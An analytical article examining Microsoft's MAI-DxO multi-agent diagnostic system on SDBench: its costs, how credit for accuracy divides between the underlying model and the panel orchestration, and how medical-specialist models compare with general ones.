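The last few points of accuracy are expensive. Moving from the cheapest GPT-5 setting to the middle one adds $938 per case and yields four more correct diagnoses in 304 cases, or about $71,000 per additional correct diagnosis. Moving from the middle setting to the most accurate one adds $3,190 per case and yields seven more, at about $139,000 each. Because so few cases separate the settings, the true figures could be much higher or lower. A hospital might pay that much to catch a curable cancer but not to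 name an untreatable disease more precisely, a choice that can't be made from the cost-accuracy frontier alone.

### Why a strong model alone orders so many tests

With the baseline prompt in 2025, the high-scoring models ordered many tests and spent between $4,000 and $7,900 per case, with o3 spending the most. A model that can think of more possible causes for a fever has more to rule out.

The baseline prompt also encourages testing, since it asks for enough tests to reach a diagnosis and does not mention money, whereas the panel includes a member whose job is to save money. Adding a sentence to the baseline prompt asking the model to keep costs down would have been a useful control, because it might have produced some of the $3,000 saving without any panel.

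Nori and colleagues say o3 tends to order reasonable but not very informative tests because it doesn't gauge how much each test would reduce its uncertainty per dollar.

An invented example shows how a reasonable test can provide almost no useful information. Suppose two diseases are equally likely, and an expensive scan looks abnormal in 90% of patients with the first and 85% of patients with the second. A doctor who suspected either disease could justify the scan, but an abnormal result would raise the probability of the first disease only from 50% to about 51%. Suppose also that 90% of patients with the first disease have recently taken a certain drug, compared with 10% of patients with the second. Asking about the drug costs almost nothing, and a "yes" without the scan would raise the probability of the first disease from 50% to 90%.

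### Where the savings come from

In the Science study, MAI-DxO asked an average of 25.5 questions before ordering its first test, while the physicians asked 5.6. The answer to a question about travel, medicines or, in the poisoning case, hand sanitizer can matter a great deal and may make a scan unnecessary. However, these figures compare the panel with doctors rather than with GPT-5 under the baseline prompt, so they do not show how much the panel changed the model's usual behavior.

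SDBench rewards this approach because it charges a flat $300 per visit. Twenty-five questions in a row cost the same as one, but an examinee who asks five, orders a blood test and then asks a sixth pays for a second visit. The physicians also had to type every question into a chat window, so they probably asked fewer. A doctor in a clinic can get through 25 questions in conversation, but a long history takes time that the flat fee doesn't account for.

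The other savings come from the panel's debate over which tests to order. According to Nori and colleagues, Dr. Stewardship made the panel consider whether a question to the patient could replace an expensive test. Dr. Challenger tries to disprove the favoured diagnosis, which can shorten a fruitless line of investigation but can also raise the cost.

The 2025 figures give a rough idea of how much each part of the system contributes to the savings. The unconstrained panel, which had the five roles but no cost tracker, spent $3,115 less per case than o3 alone. The budgeted variant added a spending limit and a tracker that shows the panel its costs. It saved another $2,339 per case but solved six fewer cases than the unconstrained panel. A little over half of the total saving therefore came from the roles and the panel's other instructions, and the rest from the tracker and limit.

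MAI-DxO could have cost even less by sending its requests one at a time. On the 56 most recent cases, the o3 panel cost $3,991 this way and $5,084 when it batched them, with the same accuracy. The savings probably arise because the first result often makes the second test unnecessary. Microsoft kept the batches because they are closer to hospital practice, where drawing blood once for several tests spares the patient extra needles and waiting. The physicians made one request at a time, so the comparison slightly favours them on this point.

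### What the prices leave out

All these dollar figures come from one American health system's price list. Prices vary between regions, hospitals and insurers, and the list omits some expenses, such as a radiologist's time reporting a scan or a patient's travel to get one. Since every examinee's tests are priced from the same list, the ranking is more trustworthy than the amounts. A saving of 84% is too large for ordinary price differences to erase, but the $706 gap between the best GPT-5 setting and the physicians could easily reverse in another country.

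The totals also leave out delay, risk and discomfort. A biopsy is counted by its billing code, with no allowance for bleeding or the days spent waiting for the pathologist. Nori and colleagues list these among the factors a practical system would have to weigh. Fewer tests would usually mean less of all three, so the omission may understate the benefit of the cheap settings. But a panel whose choices are based only on dollars could also select a cheap, slow test over an expensive, fast one for a patient who is deteriorating.

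The bill also leaves out the cost of a wrong diagnosis. It stops when the examinee names a disease, so a quick mistake looks cheap, although in a hospital the patient would go on to receive the wrong treatment and further tests. This omission matters less when comparing GPT-5 alone with its panels, because their error rates are similar, than when comparing either of them with physicians. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

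### The emergency cases

The 325 emergency cases come from anonymised emergency department records at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and Microsoft ran them as simulations too. MAI-DxO scored 80.3% on them, compared with 46.8% for the physicians.

The panel contributed little to that lead. Сизов reports that MAI-DxO hardly improved GPT-5's accuracy or cost, and Begeek's *DxO* (2026) also found almost no change. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% and cost about the same with or without the panel. If the 80.3% was achieved with GPT-5, as the 83.2% on the CPC cases was, then GPT-5.5 with a few lines of instructions did at least as well as GPT-5 inside MAI-DxO, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

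A separate study had already shown an OpenAI model outperforming doctors on emergency records without Microsoft's panel. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes how researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel graded a reasoning model at three moments, from triage to admission. The model got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). These percentages are not comparable with Microsoft's because the model was given the patient's information and did not have to ask for it, but AI outperformed doctors in both studies.

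### Why the gain disappeared

Chance could explain the difference between GPT-5's gains on the two sets of cases. It gained only about four points on the CPC cases, and 325 emergency cases are too few to distinguish a gain of that size from none. Chance is a poor explanation for GPT-5.5, whose accuracy rose by about 15 points on one set and not at all on the other. Those two gains differ by about three and a half standard errors, on a rough calculation that treats all four scores as independent.

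Another possible explanation is that the emergency cases are easier. If a model's first guess is right, a devil's advocate has nothing to correct, and if the model needs only a few tests, there is little money to save on testing. The physicians' scores support this explanation, as do GPT-5.5's, which were 72% on the CPC cases and about 85% on the emergency cases with the same short prompt. GPT-5's results fit it less well. If MAI-DxO barely changed GPT-5's score, GPT-5 must have solved close to 80% of the emergency cases on its own, about the same as its 78.9% on the CPC cases. It still got about one in five emergency cases wrong, and the panel did not correct many of those errors.

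Perhaps no one could have diagnosed the missed cases correctly. A hospital record may contain too little to settle a diagnosis, or the recorded diagnosis may be vague or mistaken, and either problem would cap the score well below 100%. A cap near 85% would explain GPT-5.5's result. It would explain GPT-5's result less well, because another model had scored about five points higher, so GPT-5 still had room to improve.

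Thin records could also make the panel's skill at choosing questions less useful. The journal's cases run to several pages and include the clue that led to the diagnosis, so a well-chosen question can find it. Emergency staff write down what they need to treat the patient and move on. If nobody recorded a finding, a better question won't uncover it, and a simulator that makes one up can only supply something consistent with the existing record.

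Overall scores cannot show which of these explanations is right, and all of them may be partly true. Microsoft could test them by giving the models each emergency record in full at the start. If accuracy stayed near 85%, the limit would lie in the records or the models' knowledge, and better questioning would not raise it. If accuracy rose well above that, the models must have been missing findings that the records contained. Physicians could also read the failed cases and judge whether the record supported the official answer. Counting how many of the simulator's replies were invented in each set would directly test the idea about thin records.

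### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft replied that accuracy gains shrink near a ceiling. A spokesperson added that orchestration helps with the wider problem of optimising accuracy and cost together.

On the CPC cases, the second half of the reply holds up well for o3 and GPT-5, which both became much cheaper to use without losing accuracy. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose sharply inside MAI-DxO, but its costs fell only slightly, so even on hard cases the panel does not reliably save money with every strong model. The first half of the reply is weaker here, because GPT-5 still had room to improve.

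The emergency cases are harder for Microsoft to explain this way. A ceiling on accuracy might hide an improvement, but it doesn't limit savings. If the panel's restraint in ordering tests were useful everywhere, costs should have fallen even where accuracy could not rise, yet they hardly changed with either GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. The models may already have been ordering little more than the minimum, but that is a guess without dollar figures for these cases, and a panel with a strict budget might still reduce costs.

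## How much of the diagnostic skill comes from the general-purpose model?

On the emergency cases, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did about as well without MAI-DxO as with it, so nearly all of the skill came from the underlying model. The contributions are harder to separate on the CPC cases, where the panel added from about four to about 22 points, depending on the model. Сизов concludes from Microsoft's figures that stronger underlying models account for much of the improvement and that orchestration adds to it. Blanco (2026) writes in *MAI-DxO de Microsoft* that the Science study acknowledges this.

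Saying that much of the skill comes from the model could mean that the model gets most of the final score unaided, or that using a better model explains most of the improvement from a weak system to a strong one. A hospital worried about dependence would want to know how well the system performs without the model, and how well the model performs without the rest of the system. The answers below are simple arithmetic on the published scores, not Microsoft's own analysis, and two of those scores are known only as "almost 69%" and "almost 87%".

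### Taking away the panel or the model

Without the panel, GPT-5 keeps 95% of its score (78.9 of 83.2 points), GPT-5.5 keeps 83% (72 of 87), and Gemini 2.5 Flash keeps 67% (46.4 of 69).

Microsoft's prompts and rules cannot diagnose anyone without a model. With GPT-5, removing the model therefore lowers the score by 100%, while removing the panel lowers it by 5%. The two losses total more than 100%, as happens whenever one part works only through the other. Any prompt, good or bad, is useless without a model, so this test does not measure the quality of Microsoft's prompts.

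The 95% also doesn't show how many cases GPT-5 solved alone but missed with the panel. GPT-5 solved about 240 of the 304 cases alone and about 253 with the panel. If the panel never spoiled a correct answer, GPT-5 alone had already solved 240 of those 253, or 95%. But the panel's devil's advocate can also steer the model away from a correct first guess. At the other extreme, GPT-5 alone might have solved all 51 cases that the panel missed, and then the two set-ups would share only 189 solved cases, or 75% of the panel's total. The true overlap is between 75% and 95%, probably nearer 95% because the same model produced both sets of answers.

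For Microsoft's headline claim that MAI-DxO beats doctors, the model's share of the lead is more informative than its share of the score. Physicians with references solved 36.1% of the CPC cases. GPT-5 alone was 42.8 points ahead of them, and with Microsoft's panel it was 47.1 points ahead, so the model supplied 91% of the lead. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 10.3 points ahead alone and about 33 points ahead with the panel, so the panel supplied most of its lead.

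| Underlying model | Share of final score reached alone | Share of lead over physicians reached alone | Share of errors the panel removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 91% | 20% |

### Dividing the credit for an improvement

Suppose a hospital switches from Gemini 2.5 Flash with the baseline prompt to GPT-5 inside MAI-DxO. Its accuracy on the CPC cases rises from 46.4% to 83.2%, a gain of 36.8 points. The hospital can change the model first or add MAI-DxO first, and the order affects which change appears to matter more.

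If it installs the panel first, the panel adds 22.6 points and the better model then adds 14.2. If it buys the better model first, the model adds 32.5 points and the panel adds only 4.3. Neither order is more correct than the other, so a reasonable compromise is to average them:

- credit to the model = ½ × [(78.9 − 46.4) + (83.2 − 69)] ≈ 23 points
- credit to the panel = ½ × [(69 − 46.4) + (83.2 − 78.9)] ≈ 13 points

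This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint gain among the parties that produced it. Here the model's share is 63% and the panel's is 37%.

The order matters because the two parts can partly substitute for each other. Of the 36.8 points, 14.2 require the better model and 4.3 require the panel. Either part could have supplied the remaining 18.3 points, which the averaging splits evenly. The size of this overlap fits the idea that the panel's roles make a weak model do things that GPT-5 already does unprompted, such as tracking several possible diseases.

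With GPT-5.5 in place of GPT-5, the division comes out differently.

| Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash alone to... | MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | MAI-DxO with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain in points | 36.8 | 40.6 |
| Only the better model can supply | 14.2 | 18 |
| Only the panel can supply | 4.3 | 15 |
| Either can supply | 18.3 | 7.6 |
| Average credit to the model | about 23 | about 22 |
| Average credit to the panel | about 13 | about 19 |

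Under this rule, the model gets more credit than the panel if the strong model alone beats the weak model inside MAI-DxO. GPT-5 alone beat Flash inside MAI-DxO by 9.9 points, which is nearly three standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent samples. GPT-5.5 alone beat it by three points, less than one standard error. The evidence therefore favours the model in the first pair but is inconclusive in the second.

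The share of the skill credited to the model depends at least as much on the starting point as on the final model. A model that knew no medicine would score close to zero with or without the panel. Measured from that starting point, GPT-5 would account for about 81 of the 83 points it scores with the panel, and the panel for about two. The result reverses when the starting point is already a strong model. GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% and GPT-5.5 inside MAI-DxO scored almost 87%, a gain of about eight points. Changing only the model would have lowered accuracy by about seven points under the baseline prompt, or raised it by about four inside the panel. The average of those two effects is slightly negative, so the panel accounts for all of the gain.

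No single percentage describes how much of MAI-DxO's diagnostic skill comes from the general-purpose model. Сизов writes that the gap between weaker and stronger models was larger than the boost from the panel. That is right for Flash and GPT-5 under the baseline prompt, where the gap was 32.5 points, compared with Flash's 22.6-point boost from the panel. Inside MAI-DxO, the gap shrinks to 14.2 points, which is smaller than Flash's boost.

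### Counting the errors instead

Microsoft could fairly object that measuring the model's share of the final score understates what its system adds. When the model alone already solves most cases, any improvement looks small by comparison. A system that raised accuracy from 95% to 100% would eliminate every error, but 95% of the final score would still be credited to the model.

The panel looks much better when we count errors, because it removed more than half of the errors GPT-5.5 made. This measure matters most for patients whose illness the model would otherwise have misdiagnosed.

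However, a better model also removes errors. Under the baseline prompt, replacing Flash with GPT-5 removed 61% of them, while adding the panel to Flash removed 42%. When applied to errors, using logarithms so that successive percentage cuts can be added, the averaging method attributes 67% of the reduction to GPT-5 and 33% to the panel. With GPT-5.5, the split is 54% for the model and 46% for the panel. Both splits are close to those calculated in points, so measuring by errors makes the panel look more valuable but barely changes how it compares with a better model.

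The share of errors removed helps a hospital decide whether to use MAI-DxO with a model it already has. The share of the score is better for judging where the medical ability comes from, and whether someone with access to the same model could get most of that ability without Microsoft.

### What a better single prompt might do

All of these figures use a model's performance with the baseline prompt to represent the model working alone. Nori and colleagues kept that prompt minimal to compare model families fairly, but a carefully developed panel has an obvious advantage over a minimal prompt.

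A single careful prompt could ask for three ranked diagnoses, the evidence against the leading one, and the cheapest test that would distinguish the three, in one reply. MAI-DxO may already be close to this, since the panel's debate takes only a few lines in the preprint's transcript. The panel members' names and their debate may matter less than what the model has to write down before it acts.

If a page of such instructions brought GPT-5.5 to 82% on the CPC cases, the model would reach 94% of its final score without the panel, rather than 83%, and the panel's contribution would fall from 15 points to five. Such a result is most plausible for GPT-5.5 because it fell so far short under the baseline prompt.

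If the model could match the panel of five simulated doctors with just a page of instructions, it still wouldn't deserve all the credit, because someone would have to write those instructions, and a well-written prompt is a simple form of orchestration. But a hospital could copy the page in an afternoon and would have little reason to buy the panel.

*Orchestrator Multi-Agent Clinical Decision Support System for Secondary Headache Diagnosis* (2025) varied the architecture and the prompt separately, whereas Microsoft combined the two. It compared a single language model with an orchestrated team of specialist agents, using two prompts, one of them based on clinical practice guidelines. The team did better than the single model when both had the guideline-based prompt, but not always when only the single model had it.

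In one of the models tested, the single agent with guidelines scored 0.554 and 0.556 on two of the study's three measures. The team scored 0.543 and 0.530 with the other prompt, and 0.613 and 0.603 with guidelines. Switching the team's prompt to the guidelines raised its scores by about 0.07, while going from one agent to a team with the same prompt raised them by 0.05 to 0.06. The study used short written cases about one symptom, so the effects may not be the same size on SDBench. Still, the results suggest that it is risky to credit a panel with a gain when its prompt changed at the same time.

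### Extra attempts and the choice of Judge

A separate problem with the ensemble's score is that the ensemble uses more computation as well as a different structure. In 2025, it raised o3's score 6.9 points above the model's baseline. A single panel accounted for 3.3 of those points, and running several panels and choosing among their answers accounted for the other 3.6. More than half of the gain therefore came from repetition and selection, which do not need a panel. The main 2026 comparison avoids this problem by using the unconstrained variant, although a panel still writes more text per turn than a plain prompt requires.

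The Judge is more likely to distort the credit given to the model. In 2025 the Judge was o3, an OpenAI model, and most of the best-performing systems also ran on OpenAI models. If o3 tended to favour diagnoses worded the way OpenAI's models word them, that bias could widen the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It would hardly affect the comparison between GPT-5 alone and GPT-5 in the panel, because both would benefit. For example, if the 2026 Judge had wrongly failed Flash on an extra 3% of the cases in both set-ups, correcting the error would lower the model's credit in the calculation above from about 23 points to 20 and leave the panel's at 13.

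The physicians who checked the Judge in 2025 did not rule out this bias, because they graded diagnoses from human doctors and from Microsoft's most accurate system, which ran on o3, but none from Gemini or Claude. A large bias seems unlikely, because the marking scale is detailed and a final diagnosis is usually a short phrase with little room for a recognisable style. Still, *MDIA* (2026), a study of another medical multi-agent system, found enough disagreement between AI graders to recommend using several of them. Regrading the stored SDBench answers with Judges from two or three companies would be a cheap way to check.

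### What the model can do without a panel

The Harvard and Beth Israel study, in which an OpenAI model beat doctors on emergency records, also tested the model on the journal's hard teaching cases. The model was o1, a predecessor of o3, and it ran without a panel like MAI-DxO's. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers used 143 clinicopathological conference cases, the same type that Microsoft used for SDBench. M3 Global Research adds that the emergency records came from 76 patients, and that across the reasoning tasks the model's answers included the correct diagnosis, or something close to it, about 80% of the time.

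That 80% is close to MAI-DxO's score, but o1 had an easier task. Nori and colleagues explain that the earlier version of the study presented each conference case as a fixed summary and asked for a list of possible diagnoses. In SDBench, the examinee has to find the facts and can give only one answer. The study is good evidence that a general-purpose model can interpret a difficult case without Microsoft's help, but weaker evidence about whether the model would have asked the right questions.

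It also shows more clearly what a better model can do. The OpenAI reasoning model often outperformed both the doctors and the older GPT-4, Michigan Public reports. Neither model had a panel, so orchestration cannot explain the improvement over GPT-4.

Asking for information and interpreting it seem to be separate skills. In JAMA Network Open in April 2026, Rao and colleagues reported that the 21 language models they tested were accurate at the final diagnosis but much poorer at the differential diagnosis, the list of candidate diseases a doctor considers while the answer is still uncertain. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) explains that they scored each model by plotting its accuracy in five areas of clinical reasoning as the corners of a polygon and measuring the polygon's area.

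One low score reduces the area of a radar chart more than it reduces the average score. On a regular five-sided chart, the area as a share of the maximum is the average product of neighbouring scores. A model that scores 0.9 on four axes and 0.2 on the fifth has an average score of 0.76 but an area of only 0.56, because three of the neighbouring products are 0.81 and two are 0.18. A model that names diseases well but lists alternatives badly would do poorly on such a scale while still getting high marks on a test of final answers.

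This weakness is close to the one that MAI-DxO targets. Dr. Hypothesis has to keep a ranked list of three candidate diagnoses from the start, when the model has the fewest facts. Rao's result therefore makes it more plausible that the panel helps with the process of diagnosis while the model supplies the medical knowledge. It also suggests that the panel's help is limited, because the same model writes Dr. Hypothesis's list.

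### Do other medical panels show larger gains?

Some results from outside Microsoft suggest a larger role for orchestration than GPT-5's results do. *MDIA* describes a pipeline of several agents that scored 62.7% on HealthBench Professional, a test built from clinical conversations. GPT-5.4 as a single agent scored 48.1%, and physicians' written answers scored 43.7%. The pipeline's 14.6-point gain over GPT-5.4 is close to what GPT-5.5 gained from MAI-DxO, so large improvements on strong models also occur outside Microsoft's test.

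*MDIA* also cites a systematic review of 20 studies of clinical agents, in which every agent beat the plain language model it started from. The median gain for single agents with tools was 53 points, far more than Microsoft has reported. Tools such as a search engine or a calculator can supply facts and results the model lacked. MAI-DxO's five roles have no outside source of medical knowledge, and on SDBench the plain model can order the same tests as the panel. The review is therefore weak evidence of what role-playing adds. The single agents also made their gains without a panel. Developers may also be less inclined to publish an agent that failed to beat its baseline.

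Details of the testing software can change such comparisons. *MDIA* points out that this benchmark's standard software passes only the last user message to an agent, although the conversations have several turns. Whatever its architecture, a system that receives the whole conversation has an advantage over one that receives only the last message.

Splitting a task among agents can also make the result worse. Nori and colleagues cite *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi and colleagues, 2025) in support of tuning medical agents end to end. Bedi and colleagues found that a system built from the best component for each stage could diagnose less accurately than one whose components performed worse when tested separately. This could happen in a system like the one in the headache study if the orchestrator sent a case to the wrong specialist agent and later steps built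 on the mistake. MAI-DxO is less exposed to such errors because one model plays every role and reads the same record. Still, Bedi's finding is a reason not to add up separate scores for the model and the orchestration as if each contributed a fixed amount.

### Rebuilding MAI-DxO outside Microsoft

Everything known about the gains on SDBench comes from Microsoft, which built both the test and the system. Outside researchers can now check part of it. 박 reports that Microsoft is releasing the evaluation code and the cost estimator. Blanco also lists the Gatekeeper and the Judge, but not MAI-DxO's own prompts. Anyone who wants to test the panel therefore has to rebuild it from the preprint's description, and may get a weaker copy.

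*GraphDx* (2026) compares three kinds of agent on DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and Llama-3.3: a plain model with a direct prompt, MAI-DxO, and GraphDx, a rival system that draws on a graph of medical knowledge. The simulated patient, the generator of test results and the Judge stay the same, so a difference in score between agents on the same model should come from the agents. The paper leaves out three other diagnostic frameworks because they choose from fixed lists of symptoms or tests and cannot hold an open conversation.

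This is the right design for an outside check, but the developers of a competing method had no special reason to tune MAI-DxO as carefully as their own system. The three models they tested also don't include GPT-5 or GPT-5.5, for which it is least clear how much of the skill comes from the model itself. And since the plain agent again uses direct prompting, the comparison doesn't show how much a better single prompt would achieve.

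### Experiments that would divide the credit properly

The most useful addition would be a third set-up between the baseline prompt and the panel. It would give one model all of the panel's instructions in a single call per turn, without the five characters. If GPT-5.5 scored about 87% with this set-up, the improvement over the baseline would come from the instructions, and the characters would add little. If it stayed near 72%, the improvement would come from the debate between the characters. The 2025 preprint contains no such test, and neither Сизов nor Blanco mentions one in the Science study.

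Researchers could test information gathering and interpretation separately by swapping findings between models. GPT-5 would question the patient and order the tests inside MAI-DxO, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would then make a diagnosis from the findings alone, without seeing GPT-5's reasoning. They would also do the reverse, giving GPT-5 the findings that Flash had collected. If Flash diagnosed well from GPT-5's findings, its main weakness would be in gathering information, which better orchestration might fix. If it still failed, it would lack the medical knowledge or judgement to use the findings, which rearranging the roles would not provide.

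A similar experiment could assign different models to different doctors. Microsoft uses one model for the whole panel, so swapping it changes Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Stewardship together. Using GPT-5 for one role at a time, and Flash for the rest, would show where the stronger model is needed. If using GPT-5 only as Dr. Hypothesis closed most of the 14-point gap between the two panels, GPT-5's advantage would lie mainly in thinking of the right diseases.

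## Could a model trained for medicine take the general model's place?

Microsoft has not published a test of MAI-DxO with a medical model inside it. All 15 models in the 2025 comparison were general-purpose. For the Science version, Сизов lists the companies whose models Microsoft tested and mentions no medical model. One of those companies is Google, which also makes a family of medical models called MedGemma, so the list doesn't quite rule out a medical model. But the only Google result he gives is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Antipov reports that the main tests used GPT-5.

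MAI-DxO's results show that a general-purpose model is good enough for this diagnostic work, but they don't show whether one is necessary. A model trained almost entirely on medicine might do as well.

### Three kinds of medical model

Some developers train a model on medical text from the start, as with PubMedBERT and BioGPT, which learned from sources such as the PubMed collection of research papers. These models come closest to being medical-only language models, since their training text included little about programming or law. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, explain that this approach had a clear advantage when models were small and computing power was scarce. Models of that generation were far too limited to play MAI-DxO's panel of five doctors.

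Most current medical models began as general ones. The developer takes the weights of a finished general model and continues training it on medical papers, guidelines, exam questions or patient cases. Google made Med-PaLM 2 from PaLM 2 this way, and MedGemma from Gemma 3. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes another example, BioMistral, which is the general model Mistral trained further on biomedical papers. The extra training adjusts weights that already encode language, code and general knowledge, so the model usually keeps much of its ability outside medicine. It may lose some of that ability by accident, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

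The third method is distillation, in which a large model generates worked examples and a smaller model trains on them. The smaller model learns what the examples cover and keeps some of what it learned before. It needs the large model only during training, so a hospital could later run it without any connection to the large model's developer.

Medicine also has software much narrower than any language model. *GPT Fusion* tested image-recognition networks trained on pictures of skin lesions. GPT-5.5 diagnosed melanoma much better when it weighed these networks' outputs than when it examined the images itself. Such a network cannot question a patient or suggest a disease outside its training, so it could give MAI-DxO's panel better test results but could not fill the role of the doctors on it.

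### GPT-4 against a medical specialist

Harsha Nori and Eric Horvitz worked on two studies of general models in medicine before they worked on MAI-DxO. At the time of the first study, in 2023, many researchers assumed that a general model needed intensive medical training to match a specialist model. The leading specialist model was Med-PaLM 2.

With a simple prompt containing five worked examples, GPT-4 scored lower than the medically trained Med-PaLM 2 on seven of nine sets of medical questions, tied on one and scored a tenth of a point higher on the other. The best-known test was MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, on which GPT-4 scored 81.4% and Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%.

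The Microsoft team then built Medprompt, a prompting method that leaves GPT-4's weights alone. It handles each new question in three steps:

1. Software converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses this to find the five most similar questions in a training set.
2. GPT-4 receives those five questions with worked explanations that it wrote beforehand. The team had thrown out every explanation that ended in a wrong answer.
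3. GPT-4 reasons through the new question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the software takes the most common answer.

Medprompt raised GPT-4's MedQA score to 90.2%, making its error rate 27% lower than Med-PaLM 2's (9.8% compared with 13.5%). GPT-4 now beat Med-PaLM 2 on eight of the nine question sets and tied it on the ninth. To check for overfitting, the team had withheld a fifth of the questions in each set until the method was final. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on the withheld questions and 90.6% on the rest.

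Medprompt contains nothing specific to medicine. It improved GPT-4's scores by an average of 7.3 percentage points on exams in subjects such as law, accounting, philosophy and nursing, and by 7.1 points on the medical question sets. It also didn't need doctors to write explanations. In a separate comparison without the repeated voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% on MedQA with explanations it had written itself and 83.8% with ones clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2.

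This is good evidence that careful prompting can make up for a lack of medical tuning. It is weaker evidence about the value of tuning, because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were different models. A cleaner test would have compared GPT-4 with a medically tuned GPT-4 under the same prompts. Medprompt also took its examples from medical exam questions, so GPT-4 was given specialist material even though its weights had not changed. Some other differences favoured Med-PaLM 2, whose developers had tuned it on parts of the same question sets and reported the best of several prompting strategies for each set. Nori and colleagues thought that tuning and prompting might work well together.

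The comparison also included no model trained only on medicine. Med-PaLM 2 was a general model with additional medical training, so its loss doesn't show how a model without general training would have done.

### Less help needed with o1

*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise a year later with OpenAI's o1-preview. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Medprompt had got GPT-4 to do some of this by showing the model worked explanations.

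With a plain prompt and no examples, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA, making fewer than half as many errors as GPT-4 with Medprompt. The team also used 275 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam of February 2024, which was held after o1's training data ended. On these, o1-preview scored 98.2% in Japanese, and GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 92.7%, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the improvement. GPT-4 with Medprompt still scored higher on some question sets, including one on clinical knowledge, where it scored 95.8% and o1-preview scored 93.6%.

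Some parts of Medprompt still helped o1-preview. Taking a majority vote over several attempts improved its score on every benchmark. A more detailed description of the task helped only slightly, and five worked examples lowered its MedQA score. MAI-DxO with o3 followed a similar pattern, gaining more from the ensemble than from a single panel. But GPT-5.5's large gain shows that a newer model doesn't always need less help.

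OpenAI's o1-preview, the successor to GPT-4, was not a medical model, but general training in reasoning improved its performance on MedQA more than Medprompt had improved GPT-4's. A developer who trained a model only on medicine would need another way to give it that reasoning ability, perhaps reinforcement learning on medical cases. MedQA cannot show whether that would be enough for SDBench, because an exam question states all the relevant facts at the start.

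### Medical and general models in 2026

The largest recent comparison, *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), tested 61 models, six of them medical, on 30 sets of medical tasks. Its main measure was a weighted win rate, which is higher when a model beats the others more often.

On 19 benchmarks with answers that software can check, the top five models were all general ones, led by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scored 0.663. The best medical model, Baichuan-M3, came eighth with 0.598. But on open-ended tasks, such as answering patients' questions or reasoning towards a diagnosis, it came third, behind two versions of GPT-5 and ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

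A ranking of models mixes the effect of medical training with the effects of size, age and budget. Comparing each medical model with the general model it came from gives a better idea of what the medical training added.

| General model | Medical version | Tasks | General win rate | Medical win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Checkable | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | Checkable | 0.461 | 0.502 |
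| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 | Checkable | 0.603 | 0.598 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 | Open-ended | 0.516 | 0.568 |

Medical training helped in three of these four comparisons and made almost no difference in the other. Warner and colleagues expect that the same training would improve the best general models too. That is plausible, though the gain on checkable tasks was smallest for the strongest starting model. A medical model can also quickly lose its lead to newer general models. Baichuan-M2, an older medical model, beat its own base model on the checkable tasks but scored slightly below a newer general model, Qwen3 30B. It still beat Qwen3 30B on the open-ended tasks.

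These rankings are an imperfect guide to SDBench, since most of the tasks involve a single question and answer. The researchers also noticed that small models and medically tuned ones were more likely to ignore instructions about the format of an answer, so they adjusted their grading to accept correct answers in the wrong format. That tendency could matter a great deal inside MAI-DxO, which also needs its model to follow a set format. A medical model might fail there for reasons unrelated to its medical knowledge.

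Medical models may also struggle with long records. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) tested models on patient histories spread over several hospital admissions and found that medical models did not consistently beat the strongest general ones. MedGemma 27B had the best overall score among the medical models, mainly because it was good at declining to answer when the record lacked the information, but it was weak at combining evidence from different admissions. An SDBench case is a single investigation, but the panel still has to connect an early answer with a late test result.

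There is even less evidence from hospitals. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes a lack of conclusive evidence that medical models consistently do better than general ones in daily practice.

### A medical model that asks its own questions

The closest published experiment to testing a medical model on SDBench used DxDirector-7B. In *DxDirector*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained this model to start from a patient's vague complaint and select what to find out next. It has seven billion weights, about a hundredth as many as DeepSeek-R1, one of the general models they compared it with.

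DxDirector started as Llama-2-7B, an old general model from Meta. Its developers continued training it on medical papers and clinical guidelines, then built 10,178 worked examples of medical problems. GPT-4o broke each case into steps and o1-preview added the reasoning behind each one, while medical experts supervised the process. In the last stage, DxDirector proposed several next steps at each point in a case. It received a higher reward for steps that led to the right answer and, among those, for steps that required less work from the human physician.

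This training teaches the model to do some of what Microsoft asks for in prompts, such as comparing possible next moves before choosing one.

The main evaluation used 26,018 cases, including 344 of the New England Journal of Medicine's clinicopathological cases. GPT-4o rewrote the opening of each case as a vague complaint, then played the physician, releasing findings when a model asked for them. Xu and colleagues report that DxDirector was significantly more accurate than GPT-4o, o1-preview, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and more accurate than medical models with 70 billion or more weights. They also tested it on 160 real cases from a Chinese hospital. In many departments, specialists judged that its diagnosis could replace their own in 60% to 75% of cases.

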